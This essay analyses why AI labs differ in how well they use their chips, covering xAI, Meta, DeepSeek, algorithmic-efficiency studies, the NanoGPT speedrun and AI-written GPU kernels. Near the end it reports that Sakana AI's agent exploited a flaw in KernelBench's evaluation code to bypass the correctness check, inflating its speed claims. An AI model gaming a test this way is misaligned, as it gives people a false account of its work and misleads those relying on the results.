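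xAI may also have replaced its main training software. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After &lt;10% MFU* reports that the company gave up JAX, a programming framework from Google, after getting an MFU below 10% with it on GPUs. It then wrote its own framework in C with the help of Grok Build, its AI coding tool. The report says NVIDIA's JAX team had given xAI priority for two years. This is weak evidence, since gentic.news generates its articles with AI and based this one on a social media post by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If it is true, even help from the chips' manufacturer did not solve the problem.

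Later in the spring, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, to serve its customers. Answering users' requests doesn't require all the chips to work in sync, so the mixture of chips matters less. Tom's Hardware adds that the cluster may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed, in which case some of the idle time was due to weak demand rather than poor engineering.

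The lease matters for forecasts of industry-wide progress because a company that can't use its chips well can rent them to one that can. Its bad engineering then wastes less of the world's compute than its own utilisation suggests. However, Anthropic wanted the cluster for serving a finished model, and a company renting it for one large training run would have faced the same mixture of chips as the owner.

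xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has continued to expand. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 AI chips at its Memphis campus in September 2026, including capacity for tenants. The company released Grok 4.6 in August, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported. According to a 9to5Mac report of the same month, it claims that the model is as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two strong models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that claim holds up, xAI has largely closed the gap in capability, though a good model doesn't tell us how many chips stood idle while the company trained it.

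### Meta

Meta allows a comparison within one company. It already had large clusters, experienced systems engineers and a good record with Llama 3, but its next models, Llama 4, disappointed in 2025. Meta then reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, and hired researchers from its competitors. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026) gives $14.3 billion as the price of hiring Wang, but that money also bought nearly half of Scale AI.

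The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at programming and at long autonomous tasks.

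Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods, and claims that the new recipe can match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". If so, a laboratory using the old recipe would need more than ten times as many operations to reach the same capabilities. Raising its MFU from 11% to 100% would provide only about nine times as many on the same hardware in the same time.

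Meta estimated this by training a series of small models with the new recipe, fitting a scaling law to them and calculating how many FLOP the recipe would need to match Maverick. It did not train a full-size model on a tenth of the compute. Porian and colleagues found that extrapolations from small models depend on how well those models are tuned. Meta's post also does not state the total compute used for Muse Spark, so the jump from 18 to 52 may have come from more compute as well as a better recipe.

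Unlike Maverick, Muse Spark was trained to work through a problem before it answers, which alone can raise benchmark scores a great deal. Meta also put more work into data. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare training material on health, and Fortune (2026) describes a separate Meta unit that builds a "data engine" for improving the models.

Meta credits the saving in compute to model architecture, optimisation and data curation. None of these is systems engineering in the narrow sense, although the rebuilt software may have made them possible. The case is good evidence that know-how matters and that a rich company can buy it, but weaker evidence about kernels and clusters. It also shows roughly how long buying know-how takes to produce results, since Meta hired Wang in the summer of 2025 and had a competitive model by the following April. Some of the improvement would have come without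 the hiring, because Meta could copy methods that other laboratories had published in the meantime.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that replaced compute with skill. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 gives V3's training time as 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and pretraining took less than two months.

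The report says that the $5.6 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the full cost of buying a cluster, though many people took it for the cost of creating the model. A company that wanted to reproduce V3 without DeepSeek's experience would have to pay for many of the excluded items too.

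The published figures imply that DeepSeek pretrained V3 at an MFU of roughly 34%, measured against the chips' 16-bit peak. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. This used 2.664 million of the GPU hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chips are twice as fast, so actual utilisation was probably lower.

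Still, 34% is a good result for a mixture-of-experts model on H800s, which have slow links. The architecture reduced the number of operations the model needed. The DualPipe schedule and other software written for these chips kept the slow links from cancelling that gain.

We estimate that the systems work saved about $11 million at the same rental price. With an MFU of 11%, the same pretraining would have taken about 8.3 million GPU hours, or five and a half months on DeepSeek's cluster. A well-funded company could easily have afforded the extra time, so at this scale money could replace good engineering. DeepSeek had less choice, because American export controls limited the chips it could buy.

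The same remedy, buying more GPUs, would be far more expensive at xAI's scale. If xAI ran 500,000 GPUs at 11% utilization, it would need another 1.3 million to match what the 500,000 could do at 40%, and suppliers may not have that many to sell.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scored 146.5 on Epoch's index. GPT-4 took about five times as much compute in 2023 and scored 126. The comparison reflects nearly three years of better methods across the field as well as DeepSeek's skill. Any advantage DeepSeek's engineers had in 2024 did not last long, since other Chinese developers did about as well with similar compute. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) named GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which come from two of those developers, as open models capable of serious programming work.

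### How quickly know-how spreads

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. In April, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and it reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

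The companies behind many of these models have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in April 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was only about six points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or about three months using the same conversion from points to months. Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving its customers, so the difference in training compute may be smaller.

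Other measurements give longer delays. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between four and fourteen months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason from photographs about assembling furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be seven or eight. It also warns that some companies host open models badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

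Even eight months is short compared with the two decades that neural networks went without suitable hardware. But the lag in capability doesn't directly measure how quickly engineering spreads, because followers can learn what works from published papers, hire people from the leaders, distil the leaders' models or start from someone else's model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the industry think DeepSeek provides a strong base model and other Chinese laboratories close most of the remaining gap by training it further. A laboratory that catches up this way has not had to solve the systems problems of the original training run, and may be unable to.

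A more direct measure came up in April 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the team that trained GPT-4.5 how few people could retrain GPT-4 with what the company now knew. According to press reports, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought that five to ten people could probably do it. Altman contrasted this with a project that took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the conversation, applies those words to GPT-4.5, but another account applies them to GPT-4. If he meant GPT-4.5, he was comparing the repeat of an old project with a new, larger one, so the contrast doesn't show how far the labour needed for GPT-4 has fallen.

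Paino was also talking about people inside OpenAI, who would have its software, its clusters and colleagues who had done the work before, all of which five newcomers with the same number of chips would lack. His estimate suggests that once a laboratory has built the tools for a large run, it needs few people to repeat it, but we can't infer from it how long another laboratory would take to build those tools.

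The same conversation gives some idea of what a newcomer would have to learn. OpenAI started planning GPT-4.5 about a year before training began, and for the last six to nine months of planning, the people responsible for the model worked on its design with those responsible for the computers. Hardware failures were much more common early in the run because the team did not yet understand the new equipment.

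One fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which the team called "very easy to dismiss", according to Lockwood. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct answer, an error in a simple PyTorch summation function, in code that most users never reach. Fixing it also removed several problems that had seemed unrelated. Others could use the corrected code once OpenAI had found the error, but the habit of pursuing such rare faults and the monitoring tools needed to find them are harder to pass on.

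### What money buys, and how soon

Pay is another sign of how scarce these skills are. *xAI sees key staff exits Musk promises moon factories*, a February 2026 AFP report carried by GPS Daily, says that competition for the best AI staff has pushed pay packages into the tens of millions of dollars and, reportedly in one case, past a billion.

Expensive chips also explain part of the pay. Heffernan cites Epoch's estimate that $48.7 billion in capital has been invested in the Memphis campus. A team that got 1% more useful work out of that equipment would add as much output as almost half a billion dollars' worth of new equipment, so employers would offer large sums for even a small advantage in skill. The reports don't separate systems engineers from researchers who invent training methods, so we can't tell which group is scarcer.

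Higher pay moves skilled people between laboratories faster than it increases their number. When xAI reorganised in April 2026, its new team leaders included people who had worked at Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Such hiring can help one company catch up while slowing another down, but may do little for the industry as a whole in the short run. Training new engineers takes longer, especially for the largest clusters, because few people can practise on 100,000 GPUs.

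In these cases, money bought some things faster than others. xAI had its first giant cluster within four months. Meta took about nine months to turn new staff and a rebuilt training process into a competitive model, though it started with a strong engineering organisation. Developers with much less compute usually match the leaders' benchmark results within four to eight months, partly by learning from the leaders' work. Good utilisation took xAI longest. Nearly three years after xAI was founded in 2023, its president thought its training performance was embarrassing.

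A company can buy engineering, but this takes roughly a year if it already has experienced teams, and possibly several years if it has to build them. These are guesses from a handful of famous companies, and the evidence would leave out a firm that bought chips and never produced a notable model. xAI is the clearest case against the idea that a company gets the engineering it needs by buying chips. But it's impossible to tell from the leaked figure whether the software was slow or the hardware was idle, and nobody outside the company knows how much better Grok would have been if its GPUs had been busy.

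## Whether engineering is a separate input or part of scaling

In spring 2026, xAI had about 500,000 GPUs. If they all ran at the leaked 11% utilisation, they completed only as many useful operations as 137,500 GPUs would at 40%. xAI therefore had plenty of compute but lacked engineering if we count chips, and lacked compute if we count useful operations.

The same choice decides what gets the credit for progress. Suppose a laboratory doubles its chips in a year and trains for as long as before. Its systems engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 45%, and its researchers find a training method that needs half as many FLOP for the same result. Effective compute then grows by 2 × 1.5 × 2, or sixfold, and there are two consistent ways to divide the gain:

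| | Compute means chips | Compute means FLOP executed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Growth in efficiency | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Growth in effective compute | 6 | 6 |
| Compute's share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale | 39% | 61% |

Better utilisation is a separate gain in the first column and part of compute in the second. If compute means money, falling chip prices also count as an efficiency gain. All these accounts are legitimate, but a forecaster who takes the growth in compute from one column and in efficiency from the other can make a large error. Multiplying the two threefold increases gives ninefold growth because it counts the engineers' work twice.

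### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei measures compute in money. He calls an innovation a "compute multiplier" of two if it lets a developer get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. The innovation can be a better architecture or "a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and he says new generations of hardware have the same effect. His list of seven factors left it unclear where systems engineering belongs, but here he groups it with the efficiency gains.

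Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds many small multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and, occasionally, one of about 10. A 2020 paper by his team suggested that algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 1.68 a year. He notes that this estimate left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it, and guesses that the figure is now about 4.

He doesn't say exactly what the 4 includes. If it includes better hardware, that would account for a factor of about 1.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. About 2.7 would be left for algorithms, data and systems engineering together. Multiplying the full 4 by the gain in performance per dollar would then count the hardware twice.

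Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that Amodei double counts in this way. He imagines Anthropic reaching 60% utilisation, then buying more chips and dropping to 40% because the larger network causes delays. Its engineers then rewrite the software to get back to 60%. Amodei might call this a multiplier of 1.5. Byrnes would rather count it as growth in compute, since the company has more chips and the same utilisation as before.

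The engineers contributed a factor of 1.5 relative to what would have happened without them, but a comparison with the previous year shows no contribution. Byrnes accepts that his method hides their work.

His second example is number formats. A new chip can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers, but engineers have to adapt the training method to keep the model's performance from dropping. If the switch cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, Amodei could credit the engineers, while an outsider who looked up the chip's peak speed would credit the hardware.

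Byrnes is guessing about how Amodei counts the gains, and he says he has no experience training LLMs. He also reads Amodei as claiming a total gain of at least 3,000-fold in seven years, which he finds unbelievable. But Amodei wrote that progress had probably sped up a lot since 2020, so he isn't necessarily claiming a fourfold gain in every one of those years. The possible double count is the stronger objection, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the rate of progress.

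### What FLOP-based studies measure

Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually count operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law with an added term for time to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance had halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year.

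The margin of error is very wide. An early version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than this rapid progress in methods. According to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, they also found that the relative importance of algorithms had declined. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, said their preferred explanation was that compute had grown much faster while algorithms had improved at a roughly constant rate.

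Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the estimate, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch to transformers, multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

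The group then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. An LSTM is a recurrent network of the type most language models used before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, and rebuilt the total as follows:

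| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for model size | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more as compute grows. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

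That extrapolation is the weak point because it runs from tiny networks to models that used vastly more compute. A slight error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the 352. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that nobody has spent years learning to scale LSTMs, as researchers have with transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, when the team varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, the same two changes accounted for most of the total.

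If their explanation is right, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from compute. Suppose researchers invent the transformer in 2017 and nothing afterwards, while developers keep training larger models. Each year's model would beat an LSTM by a wider margin, and a study that compared them would show steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer.

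This supports Sutton, since the most valuable algorithm was a general one whose advantage increased with compute. But we learn very little from it about systems engineering. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measures based on FLOP omit FlashAttention, which saves time without changing the number of operations, and methods of dividing a model among chips, which make large runs feasible. Systems engineers' work appears in these studies only as additional compute.

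The comparison with LSTMs also leaves out that transformers are easier to spread over many chips. A laboratory could get the 352-fold saving only if it could complete a run of that size.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all use the same hardware, one server with eight H100s, and race to train a small language model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. The contest began with code by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes.

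METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. In May, a group of Yale students reached 81.2 seconds (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported on X that Recursive SI, a group that uses AI for AI research, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which is 35 times as fast as Karpathy's starting code on the same kind of machine.

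Since the hardware never changed, this improvement came from methods that needed fewer operations and software that performed them faster. To separate the two, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, had AI tools estimate how many FLOP each record run used and compared these estimates with the recorded times. The number of operations had fallen almost as far as the time, so he estimated the gain from everything else at a factor of 1.1, or about 3% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

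Systems work may have contributed more than the net gain of 1.1. METR attributes a 30% speed-up to a single record that adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention kernels. Byrnes says that another entrant gained 9% by installing a newer version of PyTorch. Together, these two changes multiply to about 1.4. FlexAttention may also have saved operations, because it lets a program skip pairs of words that don't need comparing. But some new architectures probably also ran less efficiently, in which case kernel work would have made up the loss and Gundlach's calculation would show only the difference.

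Karpathy's code already used FlashAttention and combined many small operations into single kernels, so the contestants had less room to improve it. To see what earlier engineers had done, Gundlach looked at GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Training it cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in this fall in cost to cheaper hardware, 3 to a reduction in FLOP, and the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better utilisation and other savings that don't reduce FLOP.

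Gundlach's hardware figure may be too high. He uses a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, about twice its ordinary 16-bit rate. At the lower rate, hardware would explain a factor of about 5.5, and the remainder would double to about 4.5. He warns that errors in the prices and in the estimate of GPT-2's training could make the remainder anything from negligible to fairly large.

Another estimate gives systems work a much larger role. According to METR, Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, calculated that training GPT-2 had become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019, while Gundlach found that the cost had fallen about 75-fold. Yet both agree that methods have reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing each total by that range leaves a factor of about 2 for systems work in Gundlach's estimate and about 20 in Whitfill's.

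Much of the difference probably comes from which hardware they use to judge the old software. Whitfill's total includes the gain from moving to bf16, a 16-bit number format that recent chips process much faster than the older 32-bit one. Software from 2019 would waste most of a modern GPU's capacity, but it made better use of the chips of its time. So both could be right. Utilisation may have only doubled since 2019, while engineers' work to adapt the software to new chips produced a twentyfold gain. Hippke's chess experiments also suggested that much of software's value comes from making good use of later machines.

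Cost comparisons that include data spread the credit further. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model for $73 that beat GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, as Willison (2026) quotes him. That is about 600 times cheaper than in 2019. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown, which he calls a quick sanity check:

| Cause | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
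| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Systems optimisation | 2.5 | 14% |

Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, so they can't confirm Gundlach's similar figure for systems work. But they show how a fair-sized contribution from engineers can look small beside several others.

The speedrun also can't test most of the engineering that large runs need. Eight GPUs in one server don't have to send data between buildings, and hardware seldom fails during a 77-second run. Companies invest in this engineering even though it seems to save little, and Gundlach's explanation is that FlashAttention and better parallelism mainly make it possible to train models that would otherwise be impractical. A developer who can train a model ten times as large uses more compute, so the engineers' achievement appears in the FLOP accounts as scaling.

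The various annual rates are therefore not rival estimates of one quantity:

| Source | Period | What the estimate counts | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | FLOP to reach a fixed performance | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | The same, rebuilt from known innovations for large models | 2.1 |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | The same, for models the size of GPT-2 | 1.6 |
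| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Learning algorithms, apart from transformers and Hoffmann's rule | 1.3 |
| Willison, quoting Karpathy | 2019–2026 | Total cost, including hardware and data | 2.5 |
| Amodei | About 2025 | Cost, probably including hardware and systems | 4 |

### Labour and compute in a production function

Accounts of past gains can't tell us what would happen if a laboratory bought more chips and hired nobody. For that, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common form for compute *K* and labour *L* is

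*F* = (γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a laboratory increases its compute without adding staff. Its output, compared with a starting level of 1, would be:

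| Elasticity | Ten times the compute | A thousand times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however many chips the laboratory buys. Sutton's long-run argument is much stronger if the elasticity is 2, because output can then keep growing almost as fast as compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for research on better algorithms. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 1 will use twice as much compute per employee, and one with an elasticity of 2.58 will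 use about six times as much.

They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they measured compute in FLOP, so compute and labour appeared to be strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. When they measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

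An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose that wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, and the largest models need a thousand times as many FLOP as before. Relative to wages, a FLOP is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-size experiment is 50 times as expensive. Suppose also that companies now spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. If they want FLOP, they have bought more of the input that became cheaper, as we would expect with substitutes. If they want full-size experiments, they have spent more on the input that became more expensive, presumably because people couldn't replace it.

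Nobody knows which description is right. Small experiments are often informative, but Kaplan's error in choosing model sizes shows that they can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Both points favour the description based on full-size experiments, at least for the innovations that matter most.

But the data behind that estimate are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a company could run is research compute divided by training compute, so one of the two inputs never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Wu and Denain later concluded that final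 training runs take less than half of companies' research and development compute. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate only if the true ratio changed over the years.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error. Their headcounts also include product and operations staff, and compute grew so much over the period that it is hard to separate the effect of prices from other changes.

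Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) splits compute into several inputs, because progress could slow if compute ran short for experiments, for training or for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that AI research tasks are complements. It says that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model. These papers add no new measurements, because they assume their elasticities to study the consequences.

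All of this concerns researchers who look for better algorithms. Systems engineers get more operations out of chips, and for them the elasticity seems to change with scale. DeepSeek could have made up for poor utilisation fairly cheaply by renting its GPUs for longer, but Meta would have gained much less from tripling its cluster without new recovery software. In a large enough cluster, adding chips without changing the software might achieve nothing.

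### The share of cost that goes to staff

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research and development staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The estimate includes employees' equity compensation. It covers researchers as well as engineers, so the percentage for systems engineering alone must be smaller.

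The share has probably fallen since. Whitfill and Wu found that wages were a declining share of research spending up to 2024 at the four companies they studied, and chip purchases have grown enormously over the next two years.

Engineering can be important even when it is a small share of cost, because the same work can improve a cheap run or an expensive one. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A 1% saving would cover that cost once a developer spends $250,000 on training. On DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run, it would have been worth about $56,000, or 22 times what it cost. Improvements to a large cluster must cost much more to find and test than improvements to a one-minute run, but a company can spread that cost over far more chips. Staff can therefore become a smaller part of the budget even as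 each good engineer becomes more valuable.

### Whether it counts as a separate input

Engineering can vary while the chips stay the same. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) holds hardware, workload and required quality fixed, and the best AI agent it tested sped up 16 of 20 training and inference tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33×. Benchmark designers choose the starting code, so companies' own software may have less room for improvement, but reported MFU ranges from 11% to about 40%, which suggests that some of it still has plenty. If we measure compute as FLOP executed, though, any gain in utilisation counts as more compute, so engineering is by definition not a separate input.

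The supply of engineers is also partly independent of the supply of chips. Companies would not pay so much for skilled staff if the skill came with the hardware. Yet much useful engineering is publicly available. METR attributed a factor of 6.7 in the speedrun's 31-fold gain to techniques that contestants took directly from published papers and software libraries, a factor of 3 to techniques they adapted, and a factor of only 1.6 to original inventions. The scarce skills seem to be the unpublished ones, especially experience with the largest clusters.

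It is harder to say whether engineering follows automatically from spending. Amodei's account suggests that it does. He describes companies finding compute multipliers regularly, and he considers DeepSeek-V3 an expected point on the usual trend, even though he sees its main innovations as feats of engineering efficiency. Progress in the speedrun was less regular. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to two minutes and twenty seconds over the next three months. The contestants had the same eight GPUs throughout, so the timing depended on when people had ideas and worked on them.

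Companies have stronger incentives than hobbyists, and those with experienced teams have mostly kept utilisation steady as their clusters grew. Forecasters lose little accuracy by treating engineering as part of scaling for these companies. But a company that has to build such a team, as xAI did, may wait years for the results. Until then, it gets less compute than its spending on chips suggests, and engineering is a separate input that it still lacks.

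## Whether AI systems can take over the engineering

If AI systems could do the engineering, a company like xAI would have a much shorter wait, because it could get the engineering done with compute, which it can buy quickly. George Hotz, a programmer who founded the self-driving company comma and blogs as geohot, thinks humanity has only one engineering project: to build better engineers than humans. "After that, the thing we built can do the engineering," he writes.

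### The bitter lesson applied to engineers

On this argument, systems engineering is one more kind of human knowledge. A kernel programmer knows which instructions a chip runs slowly and how to arrange data to keep the arithmetic units busy, much as the builders of old chess programs knew which positions were strong. In Sutton's history, search and learning outperform such knowledge once compute is cheap enough. Kernels also suit search well because a computer can automatically check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes, so an AI system can try hundreds of versions and keep the fastest correct one.

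If AI can do the engineering, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour matters much less. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed staff, a thousand times the compute only doubles a laboratory's output. But if the laboratory uses a constant share of its compute to run AI engineers, a thousand times the compute also provides a thousand times the labour. The production function then gives a thousandfold increase in output at any elasticity.

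That result depends on the strong assumptions that AI systems can do all of the engineering and that a thousand times as many of them would get a thousand times as much done. If people still have to do some essential part, their time becomes the scarce input.

Hotz doesn't apply the lesson to everything. Human drivers learn about traffic cones from experience, so he considers it ridiculous to write rules about cones into a self-driving car. But people are born with the main parts of a brain, and he would let programmers copy those parts by hand, because repeating evolution would take an enormous amount of compute. He sees this as the last round of human design before machines take over.

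### Kernels written by AI

The best-known early results come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Its Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models try to improve on the best ones. The system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, that kernel had taken only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

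These are Google's own figures, and the gains to whole systems are small. Epoch AI measured 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, and at that rate a 1% saving equals about two and a half days of growth. The labour saving may matter more, since Google DeepMind reports that kernel optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that Google has deployed algorithms optimised by the system across critical parts of its infrastructure.

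Speed tests are easy to get wrong, and an AI system can exploit their flaws. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes KernelBench as the standard way to evaluate AI-written kernels. In KernelBench, a model must write kernels that run faster than given PyTorch programs and produce the same output. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had made such programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found problems with the kernels, and Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it bypass the correctness check. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will keep those that exploit such flaws unless someone has written a test that catches them.

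A faster kernel may still do little to speed up the program that uses it. The system in *LLM4LLM* (2026) therefore puts each new kernel back into the full language model, checks that the model still works correctly, and times the whole job. That measurement includes delays that a test of the kernel alone can miss, such as the time it takes to launch the kernel.

NVIDIA has tried to improve an attention kernel that human experts had already spent months tuning, a harder target than most of KernelBench. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 work on such a kernel for Blackwell chips for seven days without human help. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. In the kind of attention that language models use, where each token draws only on earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than the one in NVIDIA's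 library and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. When tokens could also draw on later ones, it was about 2% faster than NVIDIA's library on long texts, and the difference on shorter texts was within measurement noise.

The agent made its largest single improvement by removing a check from an attention kernel. The kernel keeps a running total and has to rescale it whenever a larger score appears. An earlier version checked each time whether rescaling was necessary, which made groups of threads wait for one another. The agent's version rescaled every time, multiplying by 1 when nothing had changed, and the extra arithmetic took less time than the waiting had. Speed rose by 8.1% when tokens could attend to later tokens and by 1.6% when they couldn't.

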